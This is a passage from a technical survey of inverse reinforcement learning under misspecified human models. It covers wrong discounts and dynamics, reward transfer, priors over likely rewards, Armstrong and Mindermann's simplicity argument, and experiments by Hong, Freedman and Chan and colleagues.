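Suppose we measure at the agent's own discount, which seems natural if we want to know what the agent prefers. The proof then shows only that f isn't adequate. An algorithm that assumes γ = 0.90 can't distinguish a reward from the same reward plus the loan, and at γ = 0.91 the two rewards can be opposites. This would also be true if the agent's discount were 0.90, so the proof doesn't depend on a mismatch between the model and the agent.

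The core guarantee fails too, but only because the algorithm is free to return a reward with an enormous loan in it. Suppose the agent's discount is γ₂ and the algorithm assumes γ₁. Let V(s′) be the value of state s′ to the agent, including the entropy bonus if the agent follows MCE. One reward that fits the agent's behaviour is

R*(s, a, s′) + (γ₂ − γ₁) V(s′).

The extra term exactly offsets the difference between γ₂V(s′) and γ₁V(s′), so the algorithm's Q-function for this reward equals the agent's Q-function for R*. For a Boltzmann-rational agent with rewards between −1 and 1 and γ₂ = 0.91, |V| is at most about 11. An error of 0.01 in the discount therefore changes the reward of each transition by at most about 0.11.

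An algorithm might not return this reward. If it always returns the reward with the smallest Euclidean length among those that fit, then for Boltzmann rationality and MCE, its worst-case error, measured at the agent's discount, shrinks to zero as the error in the discount does. This happens because the shortest reward can't contain a very large loan. The same argument works for a small error in τ if we measure the distance under the true dynamics. Skalse and Abate's result is much more pessimistic because their definition doesn't allow assumptions about how the algorithm chooses among the rewards that fit.

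If we instead measure the error at the discount the algorithm assumes, f is adequate for Boltzmann rationality and MCE, and the mismatch does cause the error. The agent behaves the same way under two rewards that are opposites at the assumed discount, so any reward the algorithm returns, however it chooses, must be at least 0.5 away from one of them. But the true reward must now contain the large loan, and we are asking how the person's reward would transfer to a new setting, where policies are ranked at a discount that isn't hers.

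In the perturbation theorem, by contrast, Boltzmann rationality and MCE are adequate, and the mismatch causes the failure. But the failure with opposite rewards occurs only when the person's preferences are weak compared with the noise in her choices.

### When errors cancel

A wrong reward can still lead to the right behaviour if the machine plans with the same wrong assumptions that the algorithm used to learn the reward. If the person is Boltzmann-rational, the best actions for the learned reward under the assumed discount and dynamics are also the best actions for the true reward under the person's own discount and dynamics. The machine therefore finds the person's optimal policy, even if the learned reward would be badly wrong under any other assumptions.

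*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves a favourable result for a related situation. An expert demonstrates a task in one environment, and the learner has to perform it in another with slightly different dynamics, as when one car learns from demonstrations on a different car. The learner uses the MCE method, which searches for the most random policy that visits each state as often as the expert did and produces a reward as a by-product.

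They compare this learner with one that sees demonstrations from its own environment. Under the true reward, the difference in expected return between the two learned policies is at most

γ · R_max · d / (1 − γ)²,

where R_max is the largest absolute reward. To find d, one adds up the absolute differences between the two environments' probabilities for each state and action, and takes the largest total. The bound is proportional to d, so a small error in the dynamics causes only a small loss. Suppose R_max = 1 and d = 0.01, which means that at most half a percentage point of probability moves from some successors to others. At γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.9, while returns can range from −10 to 10. At γ = 0.99, it rises to 99 in a possible range from −100 to 100, so even this result offers little reassurance when the future matters a lot.

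This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, because Viano and colleagues bound the loss from the learned policy, not the error in the learned reward. The learner fits the reward and plans with it under the same dynamics, so hidden terms in the reward do no harm. The result also requires that some policy in the learner's environment can reproduce the expert's visits, and it covers only rewards that depend on the state alone. Viano and colleagues justify the last restriction by arguing that an action that works well under one set of dynamics may work badly under another, so the learner shouldn't infer that the expert values the action itself.

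They also propose a more cautious algorithm, which matches the expert's visits under the worst dynamics within a chosen distance of the learner's own. They report that it performs more stably than standard MCE when the expert's and learner's dynamics differ. Both results help with imitation, but neither shows that we have learned what the expert wants.

### Using the reward in a new environment

Skalse and Abate show that reusing a learned reward in a new environment isn't safe in general, even if the behavioural model is exactly right. If the model is invariant to redistribution, and we learn a reward under one transition function but use it under another, then any behaviour we observe fits pairs of rewards whose distance in the new environment is as close to 1 as we like. The same holds when the discount changes, if the model is invariant to shaping and actions affect where the agent goes.

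Choosing the shortest reward doesn't solve this problem, because the true reward may contain a hidden bet or loan. For example, a person on slippery ground may prefer moving straight left to moving straight right, but nothing she does there will reveal it.

The guarantee improves if we limit how large the hidden terms can be. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study agents who maximise their expected return plus a bonus such as entropy. They assume that the true and learned rewards both belong to a known set, in which no two rewards are more than a Euclidean distance D apart. If the algorithm has exact data from one expert and then uses the reward under new dynamics, the loss is at most

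2D² sin²θ / η.

Here η depends on the bonus, and θ measures how much the change in dynamics matters. The shaping terms for each environment form a flat subspace of the space of rewards, and θ is the largest principal angle between the subspaces for the old and new environments. It is small when the dynamics are similar. A term of size D with no effect in the old environment has an effective size of at most D sin θ in the new one, and the loss grows with the square of this effective size.

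Skalse and Abate place no limit on D, so this bound guarantees nothing in their setting. The two papers also measure the damage differently. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the loss in the units of the reward, including the bonus, so reversing a very weak preference causes very little loss. Skalse and Abate use the STARC distance, which ignores scale, so the same reversal counts as a complete failure. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result is therefore more useful when we know the scale of the person's preferences, and Skalse and Abate's when we don't.

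Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound for one expert covers only dynamics close to the original. To transfer the reward to any dynamics, they use two experts who share a reward but act in different environments. A shaping term that doesn't affect behavior in one environment may affect it in the other. Cao and colleagues, among others, had already shown that two experts can determine the reward up to a constant if their environments satisfy a rank condition, which requires that adding a constant be the only change to the reward that leaves behavior the same in both.

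The rank condition isn't enough when the data are imperfect. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's counterexample, the expert gets a reward of 1 in one of two states and 0 in the other. The condition holds, but her actions don't affect the next state in the first environment and barely affect it in the second. Her choices are therefore very weak evidence of which state she prefers, and the opposite reward explains them nearly as well. A machine that uses this reversed reward does badly in a third environment where its actions matter.

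Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different the two environments are, the second-smallest principal angle θ₂ between their subspaces. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal for the learned reward, the loss under any dynamics is at most a constant times ε̂ / sin²(θ₂/2). The constant can be enormous. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, four actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, just two of its factors multiply to about 8 × 10¹⁵. They acknowledge that the constants tend to be large, but stress that these are worst-case values and may be possible to improve. They also extend the results to experts who don't exactly fit the assumed model, which adds an error term.

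Their experiments were more encouraging. They learned rewards from two simulated experts on a windy grid, one with a north wind and one with an east wind, using between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations from each. Stronger winds made the two environments more different, and the learned reward then worked better under a south wind and in a windless grid where the actions were swapped. But these experts followed the assumed model exactly, so the experiments tested transfer but not misspecification.

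If transfer depends on observing people in sufficiently different environments, it makes sense to choose those environments deliberately. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* seeks transferable rewards using active learning, in which the learner influences what data it receives. A well-chosen second environment can reveal a hidden loan or bet, but it can't correct a bias that the person has in both environments.

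## When does a worst-case guarantee on likely rewards give a high-probability guarantee?

The counterexamples in the previous section depend on reward functions that involve enormous hidden loans or bets, or preferences so weak that noise obscures them. We may doubt that many people have such reward functions. A guarantee that covers only the likely reward functions might hold even when a guarantee for all of them fails. This narrower guarantee would be nearly as useful if the true reward function is very probably among the likely ones.

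### Robustness on a set of rewards

We can restrict either definition of robustness to a chosen set of reward functions, the likely set, by requiring the same four conditions only there. The core guarantee and adequacy then apply only to pairs of rewards in the set, and f and g must differ on at least one reward in it. The condition on impossible data becomes stricter in one respect, because the reward that explains a likely agent's behaviour must also be in the set. Skalse and Abate introduced the restricted definition in 2023 as an extension of their main analysis. Their 2024 paper includes it from the start, because we often know something about a reward in advance, such as that it depends only on the state.

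### From a set to a probability

Suppose now that the true reward R* comes from a probability distribution, the prior. Skalse and Abate connect the prior to the restricted definition as follows:

*Suppose the likely set contains R\* with probability 1 − δ, the algorithm returns a member of the set whenever some member fits the data, and f is P-robust to misspecification with g on the set. Then R_H is in the same class of P as R\* with probability at least 1 − δ.*

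The proof begins with the case where R* is in the likely set, which has probability 1 − δ. The condition on impossible data then provides a likely reward R₁ with f(R₁) = g(R*). Since a likely reward fits the data, the algorithm returns one, R_H, with f(R_H) = g(R*). R* and R_H are both in the likely set, so the core guarantee puts them in the same class. If R* is outside the set, the algorithm may still be right by chance, so the probability of success is at least 1 − δ. The proof doesn't use adequacy or the condition that f and g differ.

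The requirement on the algorithm concerns its inductive bias, which is how it chooses among rewards that fit equally well. To use the reward in a new environment, we need an assumption about both the person and the algorithm, because a hidden loan in either the true reward or the learned one can cause failure.

Some algorithms meet the requirement automatically. Suppose the likely set consists of all rewards whose prior density is above some threshold, and the algorithm returns the fitting reward with the highest prior density. If any fitting reward is in the likely set, the returned one is too.

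The true and learned rewards don't have to come from the same set. We can choose one set for the rewards people are likely to have and a larger one for the rewards the algorithm may return. The proof still works if the core guarantee holds for true rewards in the first set and learned rewards in the second, and if, for every likely agent, the second set contains a reward that explains its behaviour.

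In this form, the condition is also necessary for an algorithm to be right with probability 1 − δ, provided the algorithm always finds a reward that fits the data and chooses it by a fixed rule. Given such an algorithm, let the likely set contain every true reward for which it is right, and let the permitted set contain the rewards it returns in those cases. Suppose a permitted reward explains a likely agent's behaviour. The algorithm has already returned that reward for the same data, so it returns it for this agent too, and the answer is right because the likely set contains only true rewards for which the algorithm is right.

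The same proof works for distances. If f is ε-robust to misspecification with g on the likely set, then d(R*, R_H) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ. We can turn this into a bound on regret. For a sound distance, the worst-case regret, as a share of the achievable range, is at most U times the distance. It is therefore at most Uε when R* is likely, and it can never exceed 1. If Uε is at most 1, the expected regret is at most

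(1 − δ)Uε + δ.

With Uε = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.095 + 0.05 = 0.145. About a third of it comes from the 5% of cases that the guarantee doesn't cover, and a better model of likely agents can't reduce that part.

Dividing by the achievable range hides how large the loss is in units of reward. Suppose the range is 1 for every likely reward and 100 for every unlikely one. The bound on the expected loss in those units is then 0.095 + 5, nearly all of it from the unlikely rewards. So a small δ is reassuring only if the people it leaves out don't have far more to lose than everyone else.

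### What a restriction buys

Positive results largely still hold on a smaller set of rewards. If a wrong model never leads to a bad inference about any reward, it never leads to one about a likely reward. Skalse and Abate make the slightly stronger claim that robustness on all rewards implies robustness on any subset where f and g differ. This isn't quite right, because the condition on impossible data can fail on the subset.

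For example, suppose the likely set contains only rewards of canonicalised length 1, and the algorithm assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 while the agent has β = 2. The agent behaves as though β were 1 and the reward had length 2, so no reward in the likely set fits its behaviour. An algorithm that searches outside the set returns the doubled reward, which has the right ordering, so the failure does little harm. But an algorithm that can search only inside the set has nothing to return.

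Skalse and Abate also prove a result in the other direction. Suppose f is adequate for P on all rewards and P-robust to misspecification with g on the likely set. If g′ agrees with g on the likely set and with f everywhere else, then f is P-robust to misspecification with g′ on all rewards. Restricting the guarantee to likely rewards therefore allows extra misspecification only in how agents with unlikely rewards behave. For ORD, a wrong β is still the only misspecification that the Boltzmann model tolerates within the likely set.

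Restricting attention to likely rewards can help much more if we measure error as a distance. Without a restriction, someone who tends to order the first dish on the menu can break the guarantee however weak the habit is, because her preferences may be weaker still. If the habit acts like an extra reward h for the first of three dishes, it moves the canonicalised reward by 0.82h. An error limit of ε = 0.1 allows a move of about 0.2 times the canonicalised length. So if every likely reward has a canonicalised length of at least 1, the error stays within 0.1 for any h up to 0.24, provided the algorithm may return rewards slightly outside the likely set.

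Negative results can fail to hold on a smaller set of rewards, because each depends on a pair of rewards that the restriction may exclude. Skalse and Abate give the example of rewards that are zero except on a single transition. No two of these rewards differ by potential shaping, so the set excludes the pairs behind the negative result for a wrong discount. A model may then be OPT-robust to a wrong discount because, they explain, the discount no longer affects which policies are optimal.

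This explanation works in deterministic environments, where, if the one reward is positive, the best policy is to collect it as early and as often as possible, whatever the discount. But it can fail in stochastic environments. Suppose a shortcut reaches the rewarded transition one step sooner than the safe route but fails one time in ten. If a shortcut that never failed would be worth 1, this shortcut is worth 0.9 and the safe route is worth γ. A person with γ = 0.91 should therefore take the safe route, while a person with γ = 0.89 should take the shortcut.

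If a person is Boltzmann-rational, the exact probabilities of her actions depend on her discount. Even in a deterministic environment, an algorithm that assumes the wrong discount will therefore often find that no single-transition reward fits all of these probabilities. Restricting the algorithm to such rewards removes the hidden loans, but it can make the data impossible under the algorithm's model.

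A more common restriction is that the reward depends only on the state and action, not on the next state. This still allows a version of the bets from the previous section, in which the reward depended on where an action led, because the reward on the following step can depend on the state reached. Suppose an action leads to state x with probability 0.5. The person receives a reward of 450 for taking the action and, if she arrives in x, a reward of −1000 on her next step. At γ = 0.9, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.5 × 1000 = 450, so the two amounts cancel. If the probability is really 0.51, the action leaves her worse off by 9.

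Both amounts in this example depend only on the current state and action. Skalse and Abate point out that, on rewards of this kind, shaping and redistribution together allow changes that neither allows alone. Since the Boltzmann and MCE models are invariant to both, restricting rewards to this kind doesn't protect the models from a slightly wrong transition function.

Skalse and Abate illustrate their high-probability result with sparse rewards, which are zero on most transitions. If the true reward is probably sparse and the algorithm looks for sparse rewards, we need robustness only on the set of sparse rewards. But f may not be robust on that set, so we still have to check.

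Suppose a person chooses once between two absorbing states, A and B. One reward function gives 900 for entering A and 950 for entering B. A second also gives 950 for entering B, but gives nothing for entering A and 100 for every later step there. With a discount factor of γ = 0.90, the later rewards in A have a discounted value of 900, so the person chooses B under both reward functions. With γ = 0.91, their value is about 1011, so the person chooses B under the first and A under the second.

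The second reward function has only three nonzero transitions, since each of the two actions in A counts as one. The restriction to sparse rewards therefore has to be very strict to exclude this pair. Limiting the size of the rewards doesn't help, because we could divide every amount by 1,000 and get the same reversal. The reversal happens because the preference for B is weak compared with the amounts we misjudge when we use the wrong discount.

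### A bound for one state

In the environment with one state, we can work out which restrictions make the Boltzmann model robust to a slightly different policy. The following simple bound assumes that every canonicalised reward in the likely set has length at least m, and that every likely reward gives each action a probability of at least p.

The logarithm of the Boltzmann policy is

log π(a) = βR(a) − log Σ_b exp(βR(b)).

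The last term is the same for every action, so it disappears when we canonicalise by subtracting the mean. The canonicalised reward is therefore the canonicalised log-policy divided by β.

Let two likely rewards R₁ and R₂ lead to the policies π₁ and π₂. Between p and 1, the slope of the logarithm is at most 1/p, so a difference in probability grows by at most that factor when we take logarithms. Subtracting the mean can't increase the length of a vector. Together, these facts give

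‖c(R₁) − c(R₂)‖ ≤ ‖π₁ − π₂‖ / (βp).

We still have to normalise. If two vectors have length at least m, shrinking both to length m can't move them further apart, so the normalised rewards differ by at most 1/m times the bound above. The STARC distance is half that difference:

d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ‖π₁ − π₂‖ / (2βmp).

Suppose there are three actions, β = 1, and canonicalised lengths run from 1 to 2. The least likely action has the lowest probability when the reward has length 2 and the other two actions tie for best, as in (0.82, 0.82, −1.63). Its probability is then about 0.041. If the agent's policy is within 0.01 of the predicted one, the learned reward is within

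0.01 / (2 × 1 × 1 × 0.041) ≈ 0.12

of the true reward. Without the restriction, the same policy error could reverse the reward completely.

The bound is somewhat pessimistic because it combines the shortest length with the smallest probability, which don't occur together. It gives 0.04 if all likely rewards have length 1, and 0.06 if they all have length 2.

A true reward at the edge of the likely set can also cause a problem. If it has length 1 and the agent's choices are slightly more random than predicted, the reward that fits has a length below 1, which is outside the set. We can solve this by letting the algorithm return rewards slightly outside the set. If it may go as far outside as a policy error of 0.01 requires, the bound rises from 0.12 to about 0.17.

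A minimum canonicalised length isn't enough without a minimum probability for each action. The rewards (100, 0, −100) and (100, −100, 0) both have length 141, but under both, a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 takes the first action almost every time. The two policies differ by about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴, while the STARC distance between the rewards is 0.5. To learn how a person ranks the inferior actions, we have to see her take them, so her preferences also can't be too strong compared with the noise.

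β and m appear in the bound only as their product, which measures how strong a person's preferences are relative to the noise in her choices. To use the bound, we need to know in advance that this product is not too small.

### The probability before and after seeing the data

The high-probability result describes the chance of success before we see any behaviour. It doesn't imply that the learned reward is right with probability 1 − δ given what a particular person did.

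Suppose there is a 5% prior chance that the true reward is unlikely. A certain policy arises 1% of the time when the reward is likely and 50% of the time when it is unlikely. If we observe this policy, the probability that the reward is unlikely becomes

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.72.

An algorithm biased toward likely rewards will still return a likely reward if one fits the policy, and its output won't show that the guarantee probably doesn't apply.

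Such cases can't be common, because the chance that the true reward is one of the unlikely ones, averaged over everything we might observe, has to equal the prior chance of 5%. So the chance of making an observation that raises it to 50% or more is at most 10%. But if the prior describes a population, and the unlikely rewards belong to a minority with unusual tastes, the algorithm may fail the same people every time, and using it on more people doesn't even out the errors for that minority.

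A Bayesian definition of robustness would require the learned reward to be within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ for each policy we might observe. We want this guarantee when we make a decision about one person. But it requires a full prior, because the probability given the data depends on how likely each reward is, whereas the result above uses only the total probability of the likely set. We also need to know how each reward leads to behaviour. A Bayesian algorithm that uses the wrong model f can report a high probability for a wrong reward, so we still need a robustness result even when the reported probability is high.

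We could also bound the average distance between the true and learned rewards. An average error of 0.01 implies that the error exceeds 0.1 at most 10% of the time. Conversely, an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ implies an average error of at most (1 − δ)ε + δ, because the STARC distance never exceeds 1. An average is easier to estimate by simulation than a worst case, but it can be small even when the error for a few rewards is as large as possible.

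Skalse and Abate call their 2023 comments on priors fairly preliminary and leave the study of particular priors to future work. Their result reduces the probabilistic question to a worst-case question on a smaller set. It doesn't determine which set to choose or whether f is robust on it.

### Who supplies the prior?

If we don't know how people's rewards lead to behaviour, we could put a prior on behavioural models as well. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) finds that we can't always solve this problem by observing the agent in more environments. The paper calls the behavioural model a planner and looks for a planner and a reward that together produce the observed policy.

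Without assumptions about the planner, behaviour doesn't restrict the reward, because any reward fits the behaviour if the planner ignores the reward. The probability of a policy given a reward is an average over planners, so it is undefined without a prior on planners, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out.

This ignorance can lead to high regret. Drawing on a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever policy a machine follows, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest regret possible. This is because a policy's regret under a reward R plus its regret under −R equals the full range of returns under R, so its regret under one of the two must be at least half that range.

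The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They show that three degenerate pairs are always close to the simplest available:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Always returns the observed policy | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each observed action, 0 for all others |
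| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each observed action, 0 for all others |

Any pair that explains the policy also gives us a program for the policy, since we can apply the planner to the reward. A few more lines of code turn this into a program for any of the degenerate pairs. So the simplest explanation can't be much simpler than the degenerate pairs. The result depends on the programming language, because one could design a language in which the intended pair has a very short name. The argument therefore applies only to languages in which the extra lines are short.

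They also show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't distinguish a reward from its negative. If a planner and a reward R explain the policy, so do the reward −R and a planner that treats every reward as its opposite. In the running example, the policy (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) fits a Boltzmann-rational agent with the reward (2, 1, 0). It fits equally well an agent with the reward (−2, −1, 0) that favours worse actions as consistently as the first favours better ones. A program that finds the lowest value needn't be longer than one that finds the highest.

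Their claim that the reasonable explanation is *more* complex than the degenerate ones has weaker support, and they state it as a conjecture. They argue that a realistic account of human bias contains a lot of detail. For example, an irrelevant number can influence how much people will pay for something, and the account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is rational, so choosing one account requires information that the policy doesn't contain.

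A fair objection to the conjecture is that the shortest description of human behaviour may well include people's real motives and limitations. The reasonable pair would then be among the simplest, and the degenerate pairs, which we construct from it, would be slightly longer. But this doesn't rule out the reversed reward, which is about as simple as the original.

A degenerate planner and reward can predict a person's behaviour perfectly, but if we want a machine to pursue the reward, we have to separate the reward from the planner correctly. This answers another objection, that the argument proves too much because it would also apply to physics, where simplicity seems to work well. We explain the history of the universe by physical laws and initial conditions, and we could construct degenerate pairs there too, such as a "law" that ignores the initial conditions and lists everything that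 happens. But to predict what will happen, we only need the laws and initial conditions to give the right result together.

People may not even have a reward function that drives their behaviour. There would then be no true pair to find, only better and worse ways of describing their behaviour in terms of wants. The definitions of robustness assume that R* exists, so they don't apply directly to this case.

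Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people regularly judge what others want and where they are being irrational, and that their judgements often agree. Since the same theorems apply to people, they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. To make progress on the problem, they suggest finding a minimal set of them and inferring the rest from data.

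A likely set can express such an assumption. If it includes rewards that penalise severe pain and excludes the negatives of those rewards, it rules out the explanation that people seek pain and consistently fail to find it. But the high-probability result also requires f to be robust to the true behavioural model g on the likely set. We can't verify this from behaviour alone, because the behaviour is consistent with many models.

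We also can't safely estimate the likely set by applying the same algorithm to many people. Suppose most people resemble the gym member from earlier, who would benefit from exercise but tends to go home. An algorithm that assumes exponential discounting infers for each of them that exercise isn't worth the effort. The estimated likely set then leaves out the preferences that most people have, and a larger sample makes the mistake look better supported. Asking people directly about their values provides a different kind of evidence, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's answers changed with the order of the questions.

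## What happens in experiments with misspecified models of human behaviour?

The worst-case theorems depend on particular pairs of rewards, and we can't tell from behaviour alone whether real people have such rewards. Experimenters instead choose a demonstrator's reward, give the algorithm a wrong model of that demonstrator, and measure the error in what it learns. Most of these experiments use simulated people. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) explains that this is because nobody knows a real person's true reward, and asking her for it requires another assumption about how her answers relate to what she wants.

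### When a better model guarantees a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether the error in the reward shrinks as the model of the person improves. The algorithm returns the reward parameters θ̃ that make the observed actions most probable under its assumed model, and the reward error is the squared Euclidean distance between θ̃ and the true parameters θ\*. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(p/q) over the person's choices, where p is the probability that the person takes an action and q is the probability the model gives it. The divergence is zero when these probabilities match.

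Their first result is negative. If actions are continuous, then for any assumed model and any finite set of observed actions, there is a possible person whose policy is arbitrarily close to the model but whose reward the algorithm gets badly wrong. In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and people whose reward parameter θ is near 1 prefer high numbers. The algorithm sees someone choose 1 and infers that her θ is near 1. Her θ is actually near 0, but she greatly overrates the numbers in a tiny interval around 1.

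Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall exactly on the observed actions. More data from the same person would also correct the mistake, because the person rarely acts inside such a small interval. But this doesn't refute Skalse and Abate's perturbation theorem, which holds with unlimited data and finitely many actions.

Their second result is favourable. The expected reward error satisfies

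E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) · KL,

where the divergence is averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Suppose we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against a reward parameter. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least c, so it has at most one peak and no straight stretches.

Hong and colleagues explain the assumption by saying that once an action becomes less preferred as a parameter rises, it can't become more preferred again. Their navigation example violates this because going up is best when the parameter is low or high but not in between. The explanation covers the single peak but not the curvature, which matters just as much. For a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 and two options, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better option. It is 0.25 if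 the options are equally good but only 0.0066 if one is worth 5 more than the other, which raises the factor 2/c from 8 to about 300.

The published proof has a gap, because it drops a term that it wrongly treats as a KL divergence. With unlimited data, a shorter argument gives the same bound. The algorithm picks θ̃ to maximise the average log-probability of the person's actions. By the curvature assumption, this average is at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² lower at θ\* than at θ̃. The difference also equals the model's divergence from the person at θ\* minus its divergence from the person at θ̃. The second divergence can't be negative, so the first is at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ\*‖², which gives the bound.

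This argument requires only the assumed model to be log-concave, whereas Hong and colleagues also require this of the person's actual behaviour. The weaker requirement helps because the designer chooses the model and can check whether it is log-concave.

### Simulated players and ten real ones

Hong and colleagues first tested the bound on three small grids with a goal, a waypoint and lava. Reaching the goal is worth 3 and stopping at the waypoint is worth 1, and 30% of moves go in an unintended direction. The algorithm has to infer the goal's value, choosing from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. One simulated person underestimates the chance of slipping and heads for the goal along dangerous paths. Another discounts the future too heavily and settles for the waypoint. The algorithm assumes neither bias exists. In both cases, the reward error grew less than proportionally with the divergence,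 and small divergences led to small errors.

The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position, and the simulated players either misjudged the engines or were still learning to play.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the game, trained a policy to imitate them, and treated this policy as the true human behaviour. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers started from a near-optimal model of the player and mixed in more and more of the human policy. The reward error fell as the model improved, and there was no sign that a small model error caused a large reward error.

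This is encouraging, but the test is mild. Mixing in the true policy moves the model directly towards the truth, while better psychology might fix one bias and leave another in place. Each experiment also has only one unknown number. In the grids, the algorithm can't infer that the waypoint is better than the goal, because the values it may choose start at 1.

### Do the objections defeat the bound?

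Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure error by Euclidean distance, assume that a single reward fits the data best, and leave strong log-concavity mostly unexamined.

The first objection is correct about what the bound does not guarantee. In the table, an algorithm assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 in the environment with one state and three actions. The Euclidean error does not change when the same constant is added to all three rewards.

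| The person | KL divergence | Euclidean error | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward (2, 1, 0), but β = 1.5 | 0.040 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Reward (2, 1, 0), but overrates the third action by 0.8 | 0.040 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| Reward (0.1, 0, −0.1), but acts on the opposite reward | 0.013 | 0.28 | 1 |

The last person has the smallest divergence and the smallest Euclidean error, yet the algorithm gets her preferences exactly backwards. For rewards this weak, c is about 0.31, so the bound on the squared error is 0.085, just above the actual value of 0.08.

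We can still use the bound if we know how strong the person's preferences are. If her canonicalised reward has length L, a Euclidean error of e < L can turn it through an angle of at most arcsin(e/L). For the second person, this gives a maximum of 27 degrees, and the true angle is 21 degrees. So we need to know a minimum strength of preference, as we did for the one-state bound in the previous section.

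Uniqueness fails for unrestricted reward functions, since potential shaping never changes a Boltzmann-rational policy. It can hold when the reward has only a few parameters, as in these experiments. Hong and colleagues deliberately set ambiguity aside as a separate problem, but this also rules out the hidden loans and bets that the worst-case theorems rely on. If one of the parameters were the size of a hidden loan, changing it wouldn't affect the assumed policy, so the log-probability would stay constant and no positive c would exist.

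This explains how they can also derive a reassuring bound for a wrong discount. If the person's discount is γ\* and the algorithm assumes γ̃, the divergence is at most

2|A| R_max |γ̃ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*)),

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest absolute reward. A similar bound covers wrong dynamics. But the numbers can be useless in practice. With four actions, R_max = 1, and discounts of 0.90 and 0.91, the limit is 8.9. A model could stay within this limit while giving a probability of only 1 in 7,000 to an action the person always takes.

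The third objection is a fair criticism of the original paper, which infers that natural biases satisfy log-concavity from experiments that test only its consequences. The objection is weaker if only the assumed model needs to be log-concave. A designer still has to check that it is, though, and log-concavity can fail when people plan ahead, as in the navigation example. The objections therefore limit the favourable bound to narrow families of rewards whose scale we roughly know. Within such a family, the bound is a good reason to expect better models to help.

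### When the algorithm is wrong about the options

An algorithm can also misjudge which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because she never noticed the cheap ones. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging.

This kind of mistake may or may not do harm, depending on which options the algorithm adds or leaves out. Suppose a person dislikes traffic and knows two routes home, one with 30 minutes of traffic and one with 40. She takes the first. The algorithm starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that each 10 minutes of traffic is worth either −1 or +1 to her, and it assumes β = 1.

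Given her real options, it infers with 73% confidence that she dislikes traffic. If it wrongly assumes that she also considered a 50-minute route, its confidence rises to 88%, so the mistake helps. But if it assumes that her options were 10, 20 and 30 minutes, she seems to have chosen the most traffic, and it infers with 88% confidence that she *likes* traffic.

Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in four 20 × 20 grids with lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best path in her own set, and the robot interpreted it using a different set. They defined regret as how much lower the robot's true return was than that of a robot that knew the right set, so regret is negative when a mistake helps. They ran 24 trials for each kind of mistake, and the median regret was 0 for every kind.

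The averages differed far more. When both sets contained the best path, the average regret was between −0.04 and 0.04. It rose to 0.23 when the robot's set contained all the person's paths and a better one she didn't have. When the robot's set contained a better path but lacked some of hers, as in the last version of the traffic example, the average was 2.06. A single trial with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half of this average.

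Freedman and colleagues also prove that the expected regret is exactly zero if the person would make the same choice from either set of options and each mistake is as likely as its reverse, in which the two sets are swapped. The harmful cases then cancel the helpful ones. This result doesn't apply to a robot that always errs in the same direction, but the designer can choose the direction. The researchers suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, which makes the person's choice less likely to look like the worst one available.

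Even this precaution doesn't always help. In another test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, although a path that stopped elsewhere would have avoided the lava. The robot assumed she had considered this path and rejected it, and the regret was 0.67.

### Simulated biases

Chan and colleagues simulated eight departures from perfect rationality, including short-sightedness, optimism, the illusion of control and ordinary Boltzmann noise. For each, they changed one part of the recursion that defines optimal values. Their main environments were 20 random MDPs with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 possible rewards. The algorithm computed a probability for each reward, and they scored the algorithm by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true reward.

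Irrationality often helped the algorithm learn the reward if the algorithm knew the bias exactly. Seven of the eight departures from rationality had some setting at which the algorithm learned more than it did from a perfectly rational person. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned 7 steps ahead behaved almost the same under all of them. The algorithm's log loss was 1.383, barely below the log 4 ≈ 1.386 it would have scored by ignoring the driving. A driver who planned only 3 steps ahead reacted more visibly to the reward, and the log loss fell to 0.690.

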